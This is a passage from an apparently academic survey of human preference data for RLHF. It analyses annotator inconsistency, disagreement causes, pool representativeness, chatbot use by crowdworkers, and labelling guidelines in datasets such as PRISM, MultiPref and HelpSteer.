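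| Measurement artifact | Confusion, carelessness or a fault in the task | Reverse the order of the responses, and look for senseless answers | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value | Check that the answer survives repetition and rewording, and fits the person's other answers | Train on it |

These tests miss differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting can both be perfectly consistent with themselves. Detecting the difference requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

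To test the categories, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

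These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' own judgment. They classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about it, so it isn't surprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content in that category. An annotator may also have scored the greeting relative to other replies they had just read. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the 57% figure doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

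The test of wording used harm ratings from *PluriHarms*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the wording and how much from ordinary inconsistency.

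### The 18.6% result

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators from the *PluriHarms* data flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a\text{'s ratings on theme } t)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{as many of } a\text{'s ratings chosen at random})\big]}$$

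They then drew five annotators at a time, took the majority verdict with 50 points as the cutoff, and compared the full pool with each half. According to their appendix, dropping the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and dropping the more consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine both.

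The bigger problem is that the measure compares ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. An annotator who carefully distinguishes a mild question about self-harm from a dangerous one can therefore get a high inconsistency score. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where a small change in who votes can change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with a randomly chosen half.

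The result shows that verdicts on borderline prompts depend on whose ratings count, but not that the discarded ratings were meaningless. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement in these data to differences in values and experience. They found that models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual annotators, which would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise.

### Clear differences in quality

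Ghafouri and colleagues concede that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and most of the evidence supports this. In HelpSteer3, when the other annotators all slightly preferred the same response, an annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. This rose to 100% when the others strongly preferred it. These rates exclude pairs on which the other annotators disagreed, and filtering probably inflates them, but agreement does rise with the strength of the preference.

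*ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems redraw scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, shows a similar pattern. Its automated judge matched people's choices only about half the time when it scored two versions less than two points apart, but 87% of the time when the gap was more than ten points.

This concession limits how far the argument applies to ordinary preference labels. Most of Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence is scores out of 100, which can change a lot without changing which response scores higher. Someone who gives two responses 90 and 40 one day and 65 and 30 the next has lowered the first score by 25 points but would choose the same response both times.

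However, the concession may apply to a shrinking share of the data. Meta found that its models' responses became more alike in quality as the models improved, so annotators had fewer clear differences to judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people did not repeat about a quarter of the choices they had called "much better". The argument seems strongest for responses of similar quality and for contested values, where developers also have the most trouble getting useful labels.

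### One dataset labelled in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the task format. They had 33 computer science graduate students relabel 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. Two students judged each pair in two formats, at different times. In one format they chose the better response or neither, and in the other they rated each response separately from 1 to 5.

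Overall agreement was similar for direct comparisons and separate ratings. Students made the same choice on 59% of pairs when comparing directly, and their separate ratings implied the same choice on 54% (0.40 and 0.38 after correcting for chance). *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a somewhat larger advantage for comparisons when people judged the look of images, 0.37 against 0.31. Comparisons may therefore be slightly more reliable.

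The format did affect individual labels. A student's choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, and students tended to disagree about different items in each. The correlation between an item's disagreement in one format and in the other was only 0.2. The overlap between the two formats' sets of most disputed items was 0.25, where 1 means identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends mostly on the task and the annotators.

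That conclusion may understate how much disagreement depends on the item. With only two students per item, whether they disagree is partly luck. Suppose two annotators disagree 60% of the time on half of the items and 20% of the time on the rest. The correlation between disagreement in one round and the next would be only about 0.17, even though disagreement is three times as likely on some items as on others. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore compatible with large differences between items.

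The evidence about annotators is also limited. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared the students with language models of up to eight billion parameters, not with other groups of people. The models disagreed about different items than the students did, but this doesn't show whether lawyers or teenagers would too.

### Why the cause matters

Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why annotators disagreed. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the cases they examined from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, unclear prompts to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal taste rather than annotator error. That is plausible, but they didn't ask the annotators, and someone who chooses at random and happens to pick the longer response looks the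 same as someone who prefers long responses.

The cause of disagreement determines the remedy. Suppose 60% of labels favour response A and 40% favour B. If everyone would prefer A on careful reading and the 40% are independent mistakes, the developer needs more labels. With 100 labels, A has about a 97% chance of getting a majority. As in Wu's experiments, moderate random error reduces a reward model's accuracy only slightly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising 25% of the labels lowered accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%.

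More labels don't help if the question is ambiguous. One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt as a real server would. Another thousand labels would show how many people read the request each way, but not what the user wanted. Making the question clearer might help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) reports that better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%. But in *Omni-Reward* (2025), PhD students with written criteria for each comparison still couldn't reach a consensus on 15% of samples.

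Neither more labels nor a clearer prompt resolves a real difference in values. One MultiPref prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response refused and the other gave suggestions. More labels would measure the split between annotators more precisely, and a clearer prompt would probably leave it much the same. The developer has to decide whose view the model should follow, or whether it should allow for both. Without that decision, an ordinary reward model will still favour one response. Zhang and colleagues found that such models did so in disputed pairs about as decisively as in pairs on which annotators agreed.

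Harvey and colleagues recommend clearer instructions for subjective disagreements too. By Coyne's distinction, clearer instructions suit annotators who apply the developer's standard but not those who represent a population. Treating every disagreement as an error can also hurt annotators. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to low agreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and refusing to pay for it.

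Repeating some items helps tell these causes apart. If annotators agree with themselves 95% of the time but with each other only 70%, they probably have different values or read the question differently. If they agree with themselves only 72% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from individuals' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but with 20 repeats, a person's measured consistency has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to assess a large pool but not to decide which annotators to drop.

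## When annotators differ from the people the model serves

When people disagree because their tastes or values differ, the preferred response depends on whom the developer asks. The annotator pool is the set of people who produced a dataset's labels. The target population is the set of people whose preferences the developer wants the model to satisfy. Annotator-distribution shift is a difference between the pool and the target population, or a change in the pool over time, that changes the labels.

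Suppose a share $p_g$ of each group $g$ prefers response X to response Y. The support for X in the labels and in the target population is then

$$p_{\text{pool}} = \sum_g w_g\,p_g, \qquad p_{\text{target}} = \sum_g v_g\,p_g$$

where $w_g$ is the share of labels that come from group $g$ and $v_g$ is that group's share of the target population. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer X, a pool that is 80% A favours X by 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. A population that is only 30% A favours it by 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. The labels make X the winner, but most of the population prefers Y.

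With two groups, the error is a product:

$$p_{\text{pool}} - p_{\text{target}} = (w_A - v_A)(p_A - p_B)$$

Here it is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percentage points. An unbalanced pool therefore does no harm on questions where the groups agree.

Where annotators and the population disagree, training enlarges the error. If the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model initially writes X and Y equally often, the ideal policy for the annotators writes X 99% of the time, compared with 4% for the population's ideal policy.

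Reward models often perform worse on labels from a different project. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that a reward model trained for one helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer3, was much less accurate on Anthropic's. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, response styles and instructions, so the drop can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

### Who labelled the early datasets

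The annotators for the early RLHF datasets were few and unusually well educated. Of OpenAI's roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors, 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, 75% were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose, reports these figures but found no further information about the annotators for GPT-4 and later work. Google acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022), its report on an early chatbot, that its crowdworkers might not reflect its users and included too many people aged 25 to 34.

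Anthropic's annotator pool was largely American. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), about half of its regular workers came from Upwork and half from the US workforce of Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdwork platform. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons because they took on more work and their pay rewarded speed.

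A survey of the annotator pool can misrepresent whose preferences the labels contain when a few annotators do much of the labeling. In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI reported that five of its 56 contractors supplied about half the data, which included written answers as well as comparisons. If contributions were equal within each of the two groups, the dataset reflects individual differences about as well as one produced by 18 people doing equal work.

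The best available figures on Anthropic's crowdworkers come from a related project in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 66% had a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the US population, and 79% were White, compared with 75.8%. Only 115 of the 324 workers answered the survey, so the figures for the whole group may be different.

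Even the gap in education might not matter much for most labels. If graduates and other people differ by 10 percentage points in how often they prefer one response to another, overrepresenting graduates by 33 points changes the result by only 3.3 points. That would change which response wins only if the population were almost evenly split. The effect could be far larger on questions about religion or politics, where groups may differ by much more than 10 points.

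### How much preferences vary between groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of chatbots to detailed information about the people. In late 2023, the researchers paid 1,500 Prolific workers, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour to fill out a survey about themselves and then talk to chatbots. The workers included US and UK samples roughly matched to the census. They wrote their own prompts, some of them about their values or a controversial subject, and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to answer in at most 50 words so that length wouldn't decide the ratings. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

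The models' ranking varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the top of the ranking also changed a lot between random samples of 100 participants. People in different regions also asked about different topics, and the topic affected the ranking. But the researchers found that people from different backgrounds preferred different answers even to essentially the same question, such as whether God exists.

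They also simulated a developer's choice of whom to ask. They drew panels from the US sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much other Americans liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people in general liked less. Panels of 100 men chose worse for the country as a whole than representative panels of 100 did. Panels of 100 White people chose better for the country as a whole than representative panels did, but worse for people who weren't White, which a developer who checked only average satisfaction would have missed.

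No model came close to pleasing everyone. Even the most popular one among Americans would be the favourite only 45% of the time when shown beside three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by chance.

PRISM can't fully separate differences between people from differences between their prompts, because each participant had their own conversations. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, part of Meta's Community Alignment project, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed people the same prompts and responses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's ordinary answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent opposite values and a balance between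 them.

Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional and religious values versus secular ones, or an emphasis on economic and physical security versus personal autonomy. For example, a traditional answer to someone struggling with a loss might offer the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

People in every country differed widely in which values they preferred, but the English answers of the 21 language models that the researchers tested almost all leaned towards secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range or further in the same direction.

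The 41% is a rough figure because each person's score is based on few choices. If the prompts were evenly divided, each participant saw about seven for each contrast. Someone who chose at random among the three selected responses would typically score about 0.15 above or below the middle of the 0-to-1 scale, so part of the spread between people is chance. But chance doesn't explain why people's scores centred on the balanced answer and the models' scores did not.

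The models' uniform responses also limit what a representative pool of annotators can achieve, because annotators can choose only from the responses they see. On average across models, a set of four ordinary responses from one model included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. Asking a model for four responses representing "diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

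To test whether this affects training, they had GPT-4o label PRISM's prompts according to one chosen value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses barely moved towards that value, even when the responses came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat the originals about 70–90% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. The experiment shows what labels can teach a model, but it did not measure what people want from it.

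The Community Alignment dataset uses varied responses of this kind. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, who earned $28 to $90 an hour, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how groups split on the same choice. The dataset is less representative than the YouGov survey that preceded it, because the annotators came from a data-labelling platform and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

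### Experts and crowdworkers

A pool can match the population's demographics and still differ from it in expertise. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowdworkers with experts in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so the main analysis kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On 246 similar items from another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

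The 9.2% doesn't by itself show that expertise matters, because two pairs of annotators from the same pool would also sometimes reach opposite verdicts. If everyone independently picks the more popular response with probability $p$, and both pairs are unanimous, the chance that they oppose each other is

$$\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{\big(p^2+(1-p)^2\big)^2}$$

At $p = 0.82$, which corresponds to an ordinary agreement rate of about 70%, this is 9%. Jha does not report such a baseline, but shuffling the four labels on each pair between the two groups would provide one.

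Better evidence suggests that the groups really differ. MultiPref's experts favoured wordy answers less than its crowdworkers did. Jha also had three language models judge the pairs, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Such a gap would be unlikely if the groups had the same preferences, unless the experts' labels were noisier.

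Yet the six models in MultiPref came out in the same order under expert and crowdworker labels. This is possible because reversals can cancel out. If experts reverse 92 of a model's 1,000 results, and 56 of the reversals help it and 36 hurt it, its win rate rises by only 2 points. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' actual win rates by similar amounts, between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

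Two models swap places only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. For $K$ models spaced evenly, with a gap of $G$ points between neighbours, the chance of at least one swap is roughly

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{G}{2.6}\right)^{K-1}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and its value is the chance that one pair of neighbours stays in order. Adding models to the same range of win rates shrinks the gaps and creates more pairs that could swap.

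| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha trusts these estimates partly because resampling the real data also changed the six-model ranking 28% of the time. This match gives less support than it seems to, because the real models weren't evenly spaced and one pair was only 0.8 points apart. With the real gaps, the same formula gives about a 60% chance of a changed ranking. Resampling also measures something slightly different, since it varies the items but keeps the same annotators' labels.

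The general conclusion still seems right, and it matters for public rankings. The top twelve models in Arena's September 2026 ranking were so close that a 2-point shift in win rates from a change of voters could easily reorder them.

Jha argues that reversals are more serious for reward models, which learn from individual labels rather than averages, but did not test this. The harm probably depends on whether the reversals follow a pattern. Scattered reversals act like random errors, which mostly average out. But if crowdworkers reverse the experts' choice mainly when the other answer is longer, the reward model will learn to favour length.

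### Judging a stranger's question

Annotators can also differ from users because they are judging answers to someone else's question. Suppose people ask for the best way to get from Boston to New York, and 60% of them want the cheapest route while 40% want the fastest. Users judging answers to their own question would favour the cheapest route 60% of the time. Paid annotators who see only the question might all reasonably guess that the user wants to save money, and choose the cheapest route every time. Their unanimous labels would misrepresent the users even if the annotators and users had the same backgrounds.

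A direct test would have the person who asked a question and several strangers judge the same answers. PRISM's participants rated answers only to their own prompts. Community Alignment includes both set prompts and annotators' own, but the prompts differ, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of having asked the question. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena's voters, who had asked the questions, favoured agreement with mistaken moral or interpersonal claims much more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

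Letting people judge answers to their own questions creates another problem, because the choice of participants then also affects which topics the dataset covers. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and participants in every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. After accounting for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 1%. OpenAI's GPT models also ranked lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena's data, possibly because Arena's voters asked more about coding and other practical tasks, though the two datasets also differed in their participants and instructions.

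### Changes in the pool over time

A developer's annotators can change over the years even if its instructions stay the same. The annotators for OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be White and American than those for InstructGPT two years later, most of whom were Southeast Asian. These were separate projects with different tasks, but a developer that combines old and new labels may be combining labels from groups that differ as much as these.

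Turnover within a project can have the same effect. If group A's share of the labels falls from 80% to 30% halfway through, support for X drops from 62% to 42% even if no one changes their mind. The developer might mistake this for a decline in the quality of X. Published turnover rates are hard to find, but Scale AI describes work on its platform Outlier as short-term and project-based, so the pool probably changes often.

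An annotator's answers may also come from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected chatbot use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. This flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. All participants were in the US and had approval ratings above 98%.

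The samples are small, so the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. But the difference between the platforms is too large to be due to chance. On MTurk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some people ran several accounts.

Simple countermeasures had mixed results. The researchers asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and found no sign that anyone did. Blocking copying and pasting on MTurk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

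For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed some that a chatbot seemed to have written. Six of those 44 had kept such answers in their data and treated them like the rest. The true share may be higher, since some researchers may not have noticed such answers.

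Both studies concern written answers, not choices between two chatbot responses. Annotators may have less reason to use a chatbot for preference labels, because clicking a button takes less effort than writing a paragraph. But they still have to read both responses, which can take several minutes. Chatbot use would also be harder to detect, because an annotator could copy the responses into a chatbot, read its answer and click a button without pasting anything back.

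The effect on the labels would depend on how much chatbots' choices differ from people's. Suppose people choose a flattering response 50% of the time and chatbots choose it 80% of the time, roughly as in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. If chatbots supply 8% of the labels, the share of labels favoring that response rises from 50% to 52%, and if they supply 84%, it rises to 75%. Anthropic's 2022 data came largely from MTurk but predates ChatGPT, so this problem would mainly affect MTurk labels collected after ChatGPT's release.

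### Whether working conditions change judgments

Even if the same people stay, the job might change how they judge answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state shift" for a sustained change in annotators' mood, attention or emotional control caused by their working conditions. They suggest that distressed annotators may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and strong validation, and that training could then spread this style. They have not yet tested this hypothesis.

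Annotators might carry over psychological strain from other work, such as labelling violent or abusive material for the same vendor. Preference labelling can also be distressing when the prompts concern self-harm, abuse or a crisis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it isn't publicly known how many people do both moderation and preference labelling.

Shared conditions would also make a large pool less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey statistics:

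$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

$N$ is the number of annotators, $n$ is the number in each cluster of annotators who share the same conditions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments within a cluster. With 1,000 annotators, clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the labels are as informative as those of 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, so the 0.1 is illustrative. Correlation does not change the average size of the bias, but makes it harder to measure.

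One of their five predictions is that annotators' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of disturbing material they have seen. Only developers and vendors have the records needed to test this. Outsiders can check whether models are unusually comforting on distressing topics, but a company may have designed its model to be comforting. A more convincing test would have annotators judge the same pairs of answers before and after a period of distressing work, with a comparison group that did other work in between.

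### Whether the pool should be representative

An unrepresentative pool is a fault only if annotators are supposed to represent somebody. Coyne distinguishes three roles developers could give them. As an extension of the designers, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. As evidence, they provide information the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community thinks. As an authority, they have some right to decide how the model behaves because they stand in for the public.

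| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As information about how opinion divides |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | As a dispute to settle fairly |

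OpenAI had the InstructGPT annotators apply its own standard. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, it doesn't matter that most of the annotators were Southeast Asian, provided that they applied OpenAI's standard. Anthropic's 2022 project let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and Coyne classes their judgments as evidence.

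Coyne argues that the right role for annotators depends on the question. A company can reasonably decide its chatbot's tone for itself, while questions about the dose of a medicine should go to people who know the answer. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the sample should represent that community. For politically controversial questions, Coyne favours giving a representative public some authority over the model. If the aim is to discover how an answer might harm people, diversity matters more than exact proportions, because a small group may notice harms that others miss.

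There is also a case against letting annotators decide. When a model follows its designers' judgment, the designers are clearly responsible for it. A company that chooses and corrects its annotators while claiming to defer to the public could escape blame for decisions it made itself. Kirk and colleagues think participation is valuable as a matter of justice, but they acknowledge that people may prefer things that are bad for them or others. They also point out that annotators rarely share in the profits from the models they help train.

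Coyne considers complaints about representation misplaced when annotators merely extend the designers' judgment. But Coyne allows that designers may themselves want to follow a community's preferences, so this argument doesn't excuse companies that want to please their customers. To find out what their customers prefer, these companies need annotators who resemble those customers, or at least enough information about the annotators to reweight their labels.

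The authority role is even more demanding because it requires random selection from the public and a company willing to accept the result. People who sign up for paid work on Prolific or visit Arena out of interest aren't randomly selected, however varied they are. It is also unclear which public should decide for a chatbot with users in many countries.

A model trained on labels from a perfectly representative pool would still rarely write what the minority prefers. In the example at the start of this section, 42% of the population prefers X, but the model would write it only 4% of the time.

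## Better guidelines and task design

A developer can also change the labels by giving the same annotators different instructions, more help or a different task. Instructions alone can affect what people prefer. In an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Researchers gave a control group standard instructions and primed other participants to hold different beliefs about what the car could do. The priming significantly changed which driving people preferred. The same could happen with chatbot answers, though this experiment didn't test it.

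### Which quality comes first

Guidelines matter most when two good qualities conflict. For the labels that trained InstructGPT, OpenAI asked annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations because, as Ouyang and colleagues wrote, truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Prioritizing harmlessness in training would have required teaching the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI left this for later because acceptable risk depends on the application and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests.

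The instructions OpenAI published are for the evaluations. They let annotators favour a slightly less truthful or less harmless answer if it is much more helpful and does not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. An annotator could therefore overlook a small error in a much more helpful recipe, but not in advice about a drug.

So OpenAI trained its reward model on one standard and judged the resulting policy by another. Annotators still preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. The two standards probably agree on most prompts, since an accurate answer is usually also more helpful. An average win rate is a poor measure of how the policy does on the few prompts where they conflict. OpenAI didn't report training a second model on labels that put truthfulness first, so the effect of the order of priorities is unknown.

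Nvidia has published more detailed guidelines for two of its preference datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to consider first whether a response followed the prompt's instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness and completeness. The table compares both with OpenAI's evaluation instructions.

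| | OpenAI's evaluations | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First priority | Truthfulness and harmlessness, with the exception above | Following instructions | Overall helpfulness |
| Length | Rambling makes an answer less helpful | Unnecessary wordiness counts against an answer | Usually neutral, but irrelevant detail counts against clarity |
| Equally good answers | Mark a tie | Choose the shorter one | Choose the shorter one |
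| Two bad answers | Rank the more harmful one lower, or mark a tie | Mark "neither response is valid" | Mark "neither response is valid" |

The last row matters because a comparison can't record that both answers are bad. In one of Nvidia's examples, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. One response gives 8 p.m. and the other 10 p.m., but the right answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on the season. If annotators had to choose, training would raise the score of one wrong answer relative to the other for no good reason. Nvidia excludes these judgments, and for HelpSteer3-Preference it removed every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. The reward model then learns nothing from such pairs, unless the developer also collects separate ratings of how bad each answer was.

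Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference also skipped requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content. They therefore avoided many of the hardest conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, but a developer who wants a reward model to handle those requests needs labels from another source.

Clear instructions don't guarantee agreement. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions made their task clear, yet OpenAI's training annotators chose the same response only 72.6% of the time.

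### How Nvidia checked its labels

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the first dataset in Nvidia's series, used about 200 US annotators, who rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Rating verbosity separately was meant to stop models from mistaking length for helpfulness. Annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. But only one annotator rated each response, so Nvidia couldn't measure disagreement between annotators.

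*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three annotators per response and added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth needed the extra two. Nvidia and its vendor, Scale AI, also clarified the guidelines as difficult cases came up. Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation and removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.

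The table shows agreement at three stages, measured by weighted kappa.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After the improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The final filter raised agreement on helpfulness by removing the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Even the 0.706 doesn't measure how much the clearer guidelines helped, because by that stage Nvidia had kept only the three closest ratings of each response and Scale AI had removed annotators who often disagreed. In total, the two companies excluded about half of all annotations, which roughly doubled the price of each one that remained.

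Human review also misses errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that a re-check, done with help from a language model, found 26 of 100 annotations to be wrong, though all had passed human quality review. The annotations described how research papers had produced their data. Reviewing them is a different task from comparing chatbot answers, but both require noticing details that someone else overlooked.

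HelpSteer3-Preference applied much the same procedure to over 40,000 comparisons, using specialist annotators for some subjects. Annotators from Scale AI mostly marked one response as "better" rather than "slightly better", while those from a second vendor, Translated, gave more cautious judgments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, even though the guidelines were nearly the same. But Translated handled all the non-English prompts. These may have been easier, so the responses may have been closer in quality.

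### What annotators say influenced them

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Nvidia also had annotators explain each choice, usually in about 100 written words. A language model checked 6,618 of these explanations for the kinds of features Sharma and colleagues had used to study sycophancy. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned anything sycophantic. *HelpSteer2-Preference* presents this as a sign that the guidelines kept annotators focused on substance.

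The categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Style" covered only tone, such as whether a response was engaging, friendly or authoritative. Length and formatting counted as legitimate considerations, and 19.7% of explanations mentioned conciseness and 13.5% mentioned structure. The guidelines encouraged attention to formatting. Their example of a "slightly better" response is a longer, more heavily formatted account of photosynthesis, rated higher partly for its style and additional facts.

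Most of the 1.4% were about responses that matched the user's writing style. Only 0.3% of explanations mentioned agreement with a belief the user had stated. Many prompts probably contained no such belief, and the annotators were judging answers to strangers' questions.

More seriously, people may not know what influenced them. Someone impressed by a confident tone can sincerely write that the response seemed more accurate. A similar effect may explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed so many errors in assertive text. The guidelines also tell annotators which reasons count, so their explanations may reflect the guidelines even when their choices don't. And Nvidia analysed only explanations by annotators who had agreed with the final verdict.

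The counts also depend heavily on the method. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that a search for words about length, such as "concise" or "detailed", found them in 4.0% of explanations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* re-examined the same dataset and reports 46.5% for such a search. The language model's figure was 23.6%.

Annotators' choices are better evidence than what they write. The correlation between ratings of verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Annotators may have learned to ignore length, but the drop could also have occurred because the average response was three times as long in HelpSteer2 and people's preference for length tends to level off.

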